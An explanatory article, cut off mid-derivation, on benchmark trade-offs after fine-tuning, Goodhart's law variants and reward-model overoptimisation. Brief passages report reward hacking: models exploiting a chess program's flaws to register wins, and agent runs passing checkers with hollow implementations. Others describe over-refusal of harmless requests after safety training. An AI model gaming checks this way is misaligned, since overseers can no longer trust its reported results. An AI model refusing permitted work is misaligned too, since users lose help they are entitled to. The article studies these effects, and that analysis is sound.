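# When fine-tuning raises one benchmark score and lowers another: metric trade-offs and Goodhart's law

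## What a benchmark score measures and what fine-tuning changes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers added conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two AI answers, to a language model's training data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell from 66.5% to 64.4%.

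Studies of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data or rewards, repeatedly find that one benchmark score rises while another falls. Many people attribute this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative about its goal once someone optimises it, and sometimes they are right. A score can also fall because the model has started to decline questions, because a scoring script parses its answers incorrectly, or by chance. Telling these causes apart requires knowing something about what the two scores measured and what the training changed.

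### Benchmarks and what they stand for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models, with one or more metrics, which are rules for turning a model's outputs into a number. MMLU's metric is accuracy, the share of its 14,042 questions on which the model picks the option in the answer key. ArenaHard's is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. In the opening experiment, the judge was another language model, GPT-4o, and the opponent on every prompt was a small model from Meta. A different judge or opponent would have produced a different number for the same model.

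A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by a metric. Chatbot Arena runs one from its visitors' votes, of which it had about 240,000 by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The ranking rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets its chance of beating competitor $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

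A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes in three.

Marketing aside, nobody wants a high win rate for its own sake. People want an assistant that is useful and truthful. That is the true objective, which nobody can usually measure directly, and the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, describes the gap in terms of tasks: a benchmark contains tasks similar to the ones people need done, but not identical, so a high score means little without some reason to think that the performance carries over. (Fodor goes on to conclude that benchmarks are no reliable guide to general ability at all. One can accept the premise without going that far.)

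ArenaHard relies on a chain of proxies. It uses GPT-4o's verdicts as a proxy for the votes of Arena visitors, those visitors as a proxy for users at large, and what users prefer as a proxy for what helps them. ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that isn't evidence that Arena visitors, who are disproportionately software developers, want what other users want.

### Three kinds of further training

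Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities, and fine-tuning changes them. The model uses the same parameters for algebra, French and polite conversation, so training it for one purpose can change its score on another.

Imitation of example answers, or supervised fine-tuning, starts from prompts paired with answers that someone considers good. The training program runs the model along each answer, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to raise it. In symbols, it reduces

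$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$. The opening experiment worked this way, with 1,300 steps of 128 examples each. Imitation picks up whatever helps to predict the examples, so length and layout come along with content even if nobody chose the examples for them.

Preference data consists of records of which of two answers a person or model judged better. One common method uses it to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula applies again with $\pi = e^{r}$, so the predicted chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on $r_A - r_B$. The reward model can then act as an automatic judge in later training. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative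 to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Both methods learn from the contrast between two answers, so if the preferred answers were usually longer, training partly rewards length.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward rule scores each one. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle starts again with the altered model. The reward can come from a reward model, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests or a final number is right. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, so that training maximises

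$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Imitation pulls a model towards answers that somebody wrote. Under reinforcement learning, if some odd kind of answer happens to earn a high reward, training makes it more common, whether or not any person would have written it.

### Why two annotation sources disagree

An annotation source is the person or system that supplies labels, votes, ratings or rewards, such as a paid rater, a website visitor, another model or a checking program. A secondary annotation source is one that developers add after the original training data. Feedback also comes in different forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, among others.

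Two sources can give the same answer opposite labels without anyone making a mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (an ambiguous sentence), the task (its wording or interface) and the annotators. Differing instructions are the clearest example. Raters whose guidelines stress caution will approve a polite refusal that raters whose guidelines stress helpfulness will mark down.

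The choice of annotators also matters. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly votes are associated with particular traits of an answer. Their score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of answer pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. Where experts, non-experts and the model GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert votes, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's votes, so all of them favored more verbose answers, the experts somewhat less. AI annotators also differ from one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of them gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and even models from the same family disagreed.

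Annotators on Arena see two answers and no answer key, and those who cannot check a claim may go by how confident it sounds. This fits earlier findings gathered in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) that people judge assertive answers more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them.

Finally, the sources may measure different things. MMLU's key records which option is correct, while an Arena vote records which answer a visitor liked better overall. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena votes were more strongly associated with structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) than with factual correctness (0.11). Confident statements had an association of 0.10, while admissions of uncertainty and refusals each had a slight negative association (−0.05). An AI annotator labelled the traits, and these correlations do not show why visitors voted as they did. Still,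 training a model on such votes pushes it towards longer answers and fewer admissions of doubt, and that change would lower its score on a test that penalises wrong guesses.

### Goodhart's law, in two versions

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many adopted a target for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

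Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that July that a statistical relationship seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted online, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and acknowledges that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships somewhat anyway.

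The most often quoted wording of Goodhart's law came after Goodhart's own. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated the remark in 1996, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the audit of British universities, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

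Goodhart's sentence concerns a relationship between two quantities. A money supply figure from 1975 could still count money accurately even though people could no longer infer prices from it. Strathern's wording mentions only a single measure, so it reads as a warning against targets in general. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects to that reading with the example of a thermostat, which targets a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure of the room's warmth. On this view, problems start when the target stands in for something that nobody observes directly, and the solution is to target the thing itself. That is hard to do for language models, since no instrument measures usefulness directly.

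ArenaHard and MMLU are both proxies, so when one rises while the other falls, we can safely infer that they measure different things. That alone does not make the opening result an instance of Goodhart's law as Goodhart meant it. Someone would also have to show that the goal behind ArenaHard had stopped rising along with the win rate. Even a weakening correlation between a proxy and its goal is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in some cases the goal keeps rising while the correlation fades.

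### Five readings of a lower score

A fall in a benchmark score has five possible readings, and several can be true at once.

- Lost ability: a model that used to solve quadratic equations now fails at them, however anyone words the question.
- Changed behaviour: the model could still answer, but it now says that it is unsure, and the metric counts this as an error.
- A different labelling rule: the new annotators call sarcasm hostile, the test's answer key does not, and the model has learned the annotators' rule.
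- A formatting fault: the model picks the right option but explains it in a paragraph, where the scoring script expects a single letter.
- Sampling noise: the model is as good as before, and another 500 questions would have shown no fall.

Fodor cites a study in which fine-tuning on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. The two scores alone fit all five readings, so they don't establish that the model lost ability. In another study Fodor cites, changing only the order of the multiple-choice options shifted accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. One analysis also found that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions was mislabelled, so a model that learned better labels would score lower on it.

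Follow-up tests can distinguish between the possible explanations for a lower score. If the cause is formatting, the problem disappears when a person, rather than a script, grades the answers. If the model's behaviour has changed, a count of refusals will show it, and a prompt that insists on an answer will often restore the score. If the labelling rule is the cause, the new errors cluster on items where the annotators' guidelines conflict with the answer key. If none of this recovers the score and the drop is too large to be chance, the remaining explanation is lost ability.

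For chance there is a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share $s$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between that score and the score on the whole pool, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

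The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. Two scores near 70%, each from 500 questions, must differ by about 5.7 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If their results correlate at 0.5, the threshold drops to about 4 points. With all 14,042 MMLU questions, a gap of about 1.1 points is enough even without this pairing, so the 2.1-point fall in the opening case is larger than the choice of questions would explain.

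Several things raise the threshold. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and on DROP, a reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Comparing many models at once also makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, gaps of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question test might show that some of those gaps are significant. Ratings based on votes are noisy too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of one model, entered in Chatbot Arena, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

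The formula also leaves out randomness in training. The same recipe with a different random seed produces a slightly different model, and the only way to measure how much this changes scores is to repeat the training with several seeds.

### What different kinds of study can show

In a controlled training run, researchers train copies of one model that differ only in their data or reward. This is the best way to trace a change in scores to a training source. But if the total amount of training is fixed, adding a new source means removing some of an old one, and that removal may be what lowered a score. The run also doesn't show which of the two scores better reflects what people want, because it doesn't measure those preferences.

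Synthetic tests avoid the problem by stipulating the true objective. The researchers write down a goal, or use a large reward model as the goal, then build an imperfect proxy for it, optimise the proxy and track both. They can therefore see where overoptimisation begins, when the proxy still rises but the goal falls. These tests can't show how often real votes and real human goals diverge in this way. Mathematical proofs are similarly limited, because they establish what follows from assumptions about, say, how large a proxy's errors can get, and someone still has to check whether a given benchmark meets those assumptions.

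Observations of released products involve full-sized models and real users, so they can show that a trade-off occurred outside the laboratory. They are weak evidence of what caused it, because a company may change the data, rewards and standing instructions all at once between versions, and outsiders see only the scores it chooses to publish.

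## Theory: when raising one score lowers another

### What one training step does to a second score

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. The gradient of a score is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the score rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters along the gradient raises the score as steeply as possible. A step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of score A, written $g_A$, also changes any other score B, by approximately

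$$\Delta B \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Training for A also raises B if the dot product is positive, and lowers B if it is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls gradients with a negative dot product "conflicting". The approximation leaves out a remainder of order $\eta^2$, which hardly matters when steps are small.

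(Strictly, accuracy has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no answers at all. Researchers work with a smooth stand-in. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, protects general ability by constraining the model's loss on reference data instead of its benchmark score.)

Training a language model on one prompt can change its prediction for another, and the size of the change depends on how much the two prompts rely on the same parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this change with a formula that includes a factor comparing how the parameters affect the two outputs. The paper applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model trained to decline harmful requests starts to decline harmless ones.

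Take a toy model with two parameters, where A has the gradient (3, 1) and B has (−1, 2). The dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the scores conflict. With $\eta = 0.1$, four possible steps have these effects:

| Direction of the step | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's gradient, (3, 1) | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| B's gradient, (−1, 2) | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| The sum of the two, (2, 3) | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| A's gradient with the conflict removed, (2.8, 1.4) | +0.98 | 0 |

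Training only for A or only for B produces a trade-off, but a step along the sum of their gradients raises both scores. That step is slightly longer than the one along A's gradient, but at equal length it still gives +0.79 and +0.35. The last row uses the method from *Gradient Surgery*, which subtracts from A's gradient the part that points against B's. This removes B's loss and reduces A's gain by 0.02. An observed trade-off therefore doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since it may have occurred only because the training didn't include B.

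However, adding the gradients does not reliably solve the problem. If A's scale were ten times as large, its gradient would be (30, 10) and the sum would be (29, 12). A step along that sum would lower B by 0.5. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) likewise argues that, for language models, a weighted sum can miss a direction that improves both objectives.

The dot product also describes only one step, while a training run has thousands, each with new gradients. *Gradient Surgery* reports that removing conflicts substantially improved learning. But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their presence or absence did not predict performance well. So a negative dot product can explain why a particular step hurt B, but it is weak evidence about the final result of the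 run.

### The Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. If a model is on the frontier, raising one of its scores has to lower another. If it is below the frontier, some other attainable model is better on at least one score and worse on none.

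In the opening experiment, ArenaHard rose and MMLU fell, so neither version of the model dominates the other. This doesn't show that either version is on the frontier, because the scores don't rule out a third model that would dominate both by doing slightly better than them on each test.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a local condition called Pareto stationarity, which a model meets if no direction has a positive dot product with the gradient of every objective. With two scores, a model is stationary only if one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, which is a far stronger condition than a negative dot product between them. With twenty scores, it is more likely that no direction improves them all. A stationary model may still be off the frontier, since a quite different set of parameters could beat it.

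What developers can attain depends on the model's size, the data, the budget and the training method. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) gives an example in which the method caused most of a large loss on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. After safety training on the parts of a Mistral model that the paper's diagnosis marked as risky, the model scored 27.78%. With the conflict-removing projection added to that training, it scored 51.43%. Training the parts marked as safe, again with the projection, gave 53.46% and kept safety performance robust.

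The choice between standard fine-tuning methods also affects the trade-off. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Qwen model to give less weight to power as a value, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by direct preference optimisation, and examined six checkpoints from each run. The two runs passed through distinct regions of a plot of the intended change against the side effects on other values.

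Researchers often call this kind of loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines it as the general score before safety training minus the score afterwards. This difference measures the loss from one run with one recipe, although the word "tax" suggests that the loss is unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such results, concludes that they justify measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness must fall.

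### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law concerns a score and the goal it is meant to measure, whereas A and B have so far been two scores of equal standing. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

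In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own 500 questions. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 73.8% on average, and the extra 3.8 points are luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to correct for, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the winner's score.

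In the **extremal** variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases, or the underlying process may change past some point. For example, a safety benchmark might count refusals of dangerous requests. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more of them may well have better judgement, but a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score without any judgement. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate.

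In **causal** Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that raises the proxy without the usual effect on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two correlated school tests. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. Practice in the multiple-choice format could do the same to two AI benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to preference training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The crudest form is changing the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades, and training a model on the test questions comes close to that.

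In the **adversarial** form, another party with its own goals exploits the metric. A company whose sales depend on its leaderboard rank might study which layouts visitors vote for and train its model to use them, whether or not they help anyone. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a later experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the program to register a win.

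The boundaries between the variants are not sharp. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies 2,243 recorded agent runs as extremal. Their hollow implementations satisfied the checking program without doing the work. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, they could equally count as causal, since the agent acted on the metric and bypassed the goal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force because, in the example of the 20 versions, the noise was there before anyone applied pressure.

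The variants of Goodhart's law are still useful for choosing a remedy. Testing on new questions shows when a model scored highest by luck, but it doesn't fix a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores.

### The Gaussian case

The regressional variant has a simple mathematical form. Let $G$ be a model's true quality and $M$ its score, both measured from their averages, with

$$M = G + \xi,$$

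where $\xi$ is the error. (Majka and El-Mhamdi write the error with different signs in different parts of their paper. The formulas here use this one.) Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is negative if better models tend to have errors that understate them. The variance of the score is then $a + b + 2c$, and its covariance with the goal is $a + c$.

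If goal and error are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the expected goal at a given score lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi represent optimisation as selection, keeping only the models that score above a threshold and then raising it. When the threshold is high, most of the remaining models score just above it, so their expected goal value grows with this same slope.

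For $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, the slope is 1/5, or 0.2, so a ten-point gain in the score consists of two points of real improvement and eight points of error. When the error is independent of the goal, as here, the slope equals $\rho^2$, the square of the correlation between score and goal. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this to choosing the best of $N$ candidates. The winner's expected gain in score is proportional to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, and a fraction $\rho^2$ of that gain is real. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the gain by only about 1.4, and the fraction due to error stays the same.

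Now let $c = -1.5$. The slope becomes $(1 - 1.5)/(5 - 3) = -0.25$, so a ten-point gain in the score comes with an expected loss of 2.5 points in the goal. Something like this could happen if voters marked down careful answers for sounding unsure and so underrated the better models most.

The slope is negative only when $c < -a$, which is possible only if the error varies more than the goal does. Majka and El-Mhamdi's main lemma assumes the opposite, $a > b$, which means the goal always rises. Their conclusion that negative covariance helps the goal also depends on this assumption. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, moving $c$ from 0 to −1.5 raises the slope from 0.8 to 1.25, but if the two variances are swapped, the same change turns a gain into a loss. Applying the result to a benchmark therefore requires knowing whether quality or error accounts for more of the spread in its scores, and among closely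 matched models it could easily be error.

In the Gaussian case, the expected goal changes linearly with the score, so selecting for a higher score either helps at a constant rate or does harm from the start. In the example with the negative slope, score and goal have a correlation of −0.35 before any selection, which a pilot study could detect. The Gaussian case can explain gains that are smaller than they look, but not a goal that rises and then falls, which researchers have measured in experiments with a known objective.

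### Benign, weak and strong cases

Even with a positive slope, the correlation between score and goal weakens among candidates that score above a high threshold, because their scores are nearly the same while their true quality still varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore look at the expected value of the goal as well as the correlation, and define four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy becomes extreme |
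|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The correlation stays positive and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The Gaussian example with slope 0.2 is benign, and the one with slope −0.25 is strong. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), uses some of the same words differently. It calls the law weak when the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong when it is negative.

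### Why heavy-tailed errors matter

Which outcome occurs depends largely on how often extreme errors happen. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A standard Gaussian quantity exceeds 10 about once in $10^{23}$ draws, while a heavy-tailed quantity whose chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ does so once in a thousand. If the error is heavy-tailed in this way and the goal is Gaussian, an extremely high score almost certainly reflects an extremely large error.

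El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze several combinations of distributions for the goal and the error, assuming the two are independent. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the expected goal rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off. When the error follows a power law (a tail like $1/x^3$), the expected goal rises, peaks and then falls back to its value without selection. Modest selection removes the poor models, but extreme selection depends only on the size of the error, so the selected models are of average quality.

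They derive a rough rule from the power-law case that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ may be counterproductive. For a correlation $\rho$ of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, so the rule would support selecting only down to the top 17%. This treats Arena's rankings as the goal and assumes power-law errors, which nobody has shown ArenaHard to have.

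With independent errors, overoptimisation at worst wastes the gains. To end up below the starting point, the error has to depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worse a model is, the larger its error tends to be. The goal is exponentially distributed with a minimum of zero, and the error follows a power law whose density falls like $1/x^s$ above a smallest value $\eta$ (no longer a step size). Among models that score above a high threshold $m$, the expected goal is then approximately

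$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{s-1},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. That is a strong case. Oddly, a larger $s$ means a lighter tail but a faster fall. With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for $s = 3$ and 0.001 for $s = 4$. So tail weight alone does not determine the damage. It also matters which models the large errors belong to.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers misjudge how quickly its suggestions change a user's taste. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal across all candidates and still select one that is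 far from the best.

Fine-tuning usually shifts a model's probabilities rather than selecting from a fixed pool, often under a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the analysis to this setting and prove that the penalty fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then raise its average reward by making a few vastly overrated answers slightly more common. Suppose the starting model produces answers with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. If $t$ is one million, giving such answers once in 100,000 replies adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 replies are as good as before, so the model's usefulness hardly changes. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness is unbounded, relaxing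 the penalty raises expected usefulness without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two real reward models and found evidence that their rewards have light tails. Rewards for 16,000 text sequences written by a Llama model looked approximately Gaussian. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have added only about 0.026 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for such a large divergence. However, rewards for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous for one of the two models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

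That leaves a puzzle, because other experiments do find overoptimisation with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is dependence between error and goal, and they give a neat example of how it can work. Suppose true quality is Gaussian, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes moderate, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. Beyond a certain reward, nearly all the answers are mediocre ones with lucky errors, so the expected quality falls back to average. No heavy tail is involved. (They also allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may simply have had heavier tails.)

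Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error, and developers can't know in advance which case applies. They regard the strong case as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. The uncertainty is real, but it doesn't make the strong case the default, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and developers who can't measure the tail can't know that it is heavy. The argument does support caution about optimising a proxy far beyond the range in which anyone has compared it with human judgement.

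### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a different model, with no random error. The world has $L$ attributes, and its total value to people increases with each of them. Limited resources constrain which combinations are possible, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system optimises a proxy that omits at least one of these attributes.

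Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 3, and diversity and well-being both start at 5. The squares add up to 68, which is below the limit of 100. Total value is 16 and the proxy is 6. The system can first raise revenue and engagement to 5 without changing the other two, which brings the proxy to 10 and total value to 20, the most the constraint allows. Raising the proxy further requires reducing diversity and well-being. At the proxy's maximum of 14.1, both have fallen to zero and total value is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

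Here the loss has a floor, since nothing is gained by pushing diversity below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which total value ends up below any level one cares to name:

- The possible states with at least a given total value form a compact set, whatever that value is. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse.
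- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The system optimises the proxy completely, reaching its maximum or raising it without end.

Under these conditions, the theorem holds whichever attributes the designers chose and however the system searches. The system can sacrifice more and more of an omitted attribute for smaller and smaller gains in the proxy. Total value falls because of diminishing returns. If attributes always traded one for one, total value would stay level as the proxy rose, and the theorem would not apply.

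More encouragingly, they also prove that any increase in the proxy near the starting point increases total value, provided that the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use and the system wastes nothing. When this no longer holds, the designers can stop, choose a new proxy and continue.

### How well real fine-tuning fits the assumptions

The condition of complete optimisation fits fine-tuning worst. The opening experiment stopped after 1,300 steps, and a KL penalty restrains many reinforcement learning runs. A theorem about the limit doesn't determine where on the curve such a run ends. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models how the outcome depends on the optimiser's capabilities. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a flawed proxy brings about catastrophe. But however little the designers can specify about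 the true reward, some proxy improves on the present if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, where high reward goes with real quality early in training but stops doing so once outputs no longer resemble those the reward was built on.

Fine-tuning also rarely starts at the frontier. In the recommendation example, value rose as long as there was slack, and the Mistral results suggest that language models can have plenty of slack. If a benchmark score falls while a language model could still improve on everything, the scarcity in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't explain the drop. A poor choice of direction, as in the gradient example, is a better explanation.

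Real proxies seldom omit an attribute completely. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena votes had a weak positive association with factual correctness, so training on them gives correctness some weight, though perhaps too little. Benchmark scores such as accuracy also can't go below zero, so "arbitrarily low" can only describe the underlying value that the score is meant to represent.

Some trade-offs do come from real limits, such as a fixed training budget or the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose one metric rewards a guess on a hard question, and another rewards "I don't know" and penalises wrong guesses. The two replies compete for probability, so a model that doesn't know the answer can raise one score only by lowering the other, and adjusting gradients can't change that. Learning the answer removes the conflict, because a correct reply can satisfy both metrics.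 Labels that contradict each other on the same answer impose a similar limit.

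## Experiments in which the true objective is known

The theorems don't establish whether a real training run stops before the goal peaks or well after. Finding out requires measuring the goal throughout the run, and human judgement is expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) spent $242 on crowdworkers each time they compared one model with a reference model on 805 instructions. At that rate, measuring fifty checkpoints would cost about $12,000. Neighbouring checkpoints also differ so little that each measurement needs many human judgements to tell them apart.

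*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used human judges to evaluate summaries from models trained against a reward model at several strengths of optimisation. As optimisation increased, the summaries first improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Most later experiments are synthetic tests in which a "gold" model (a large reward model or strong judge) supplies the true objective. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a weaker proxy on those labels. Since a gold score takes only computing time, they can measure it at every step.

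### The rise and fall of the gold score

Later experiments followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.

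They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generated $n$ answers to each prompt with the unchanged language model and selected the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they updated the model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation in both cases by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and choosing among 60,000 gives a KL of 10.

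Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score from the starting model's average. The results fitted these two curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which puts the peak at

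$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad \text{with height } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

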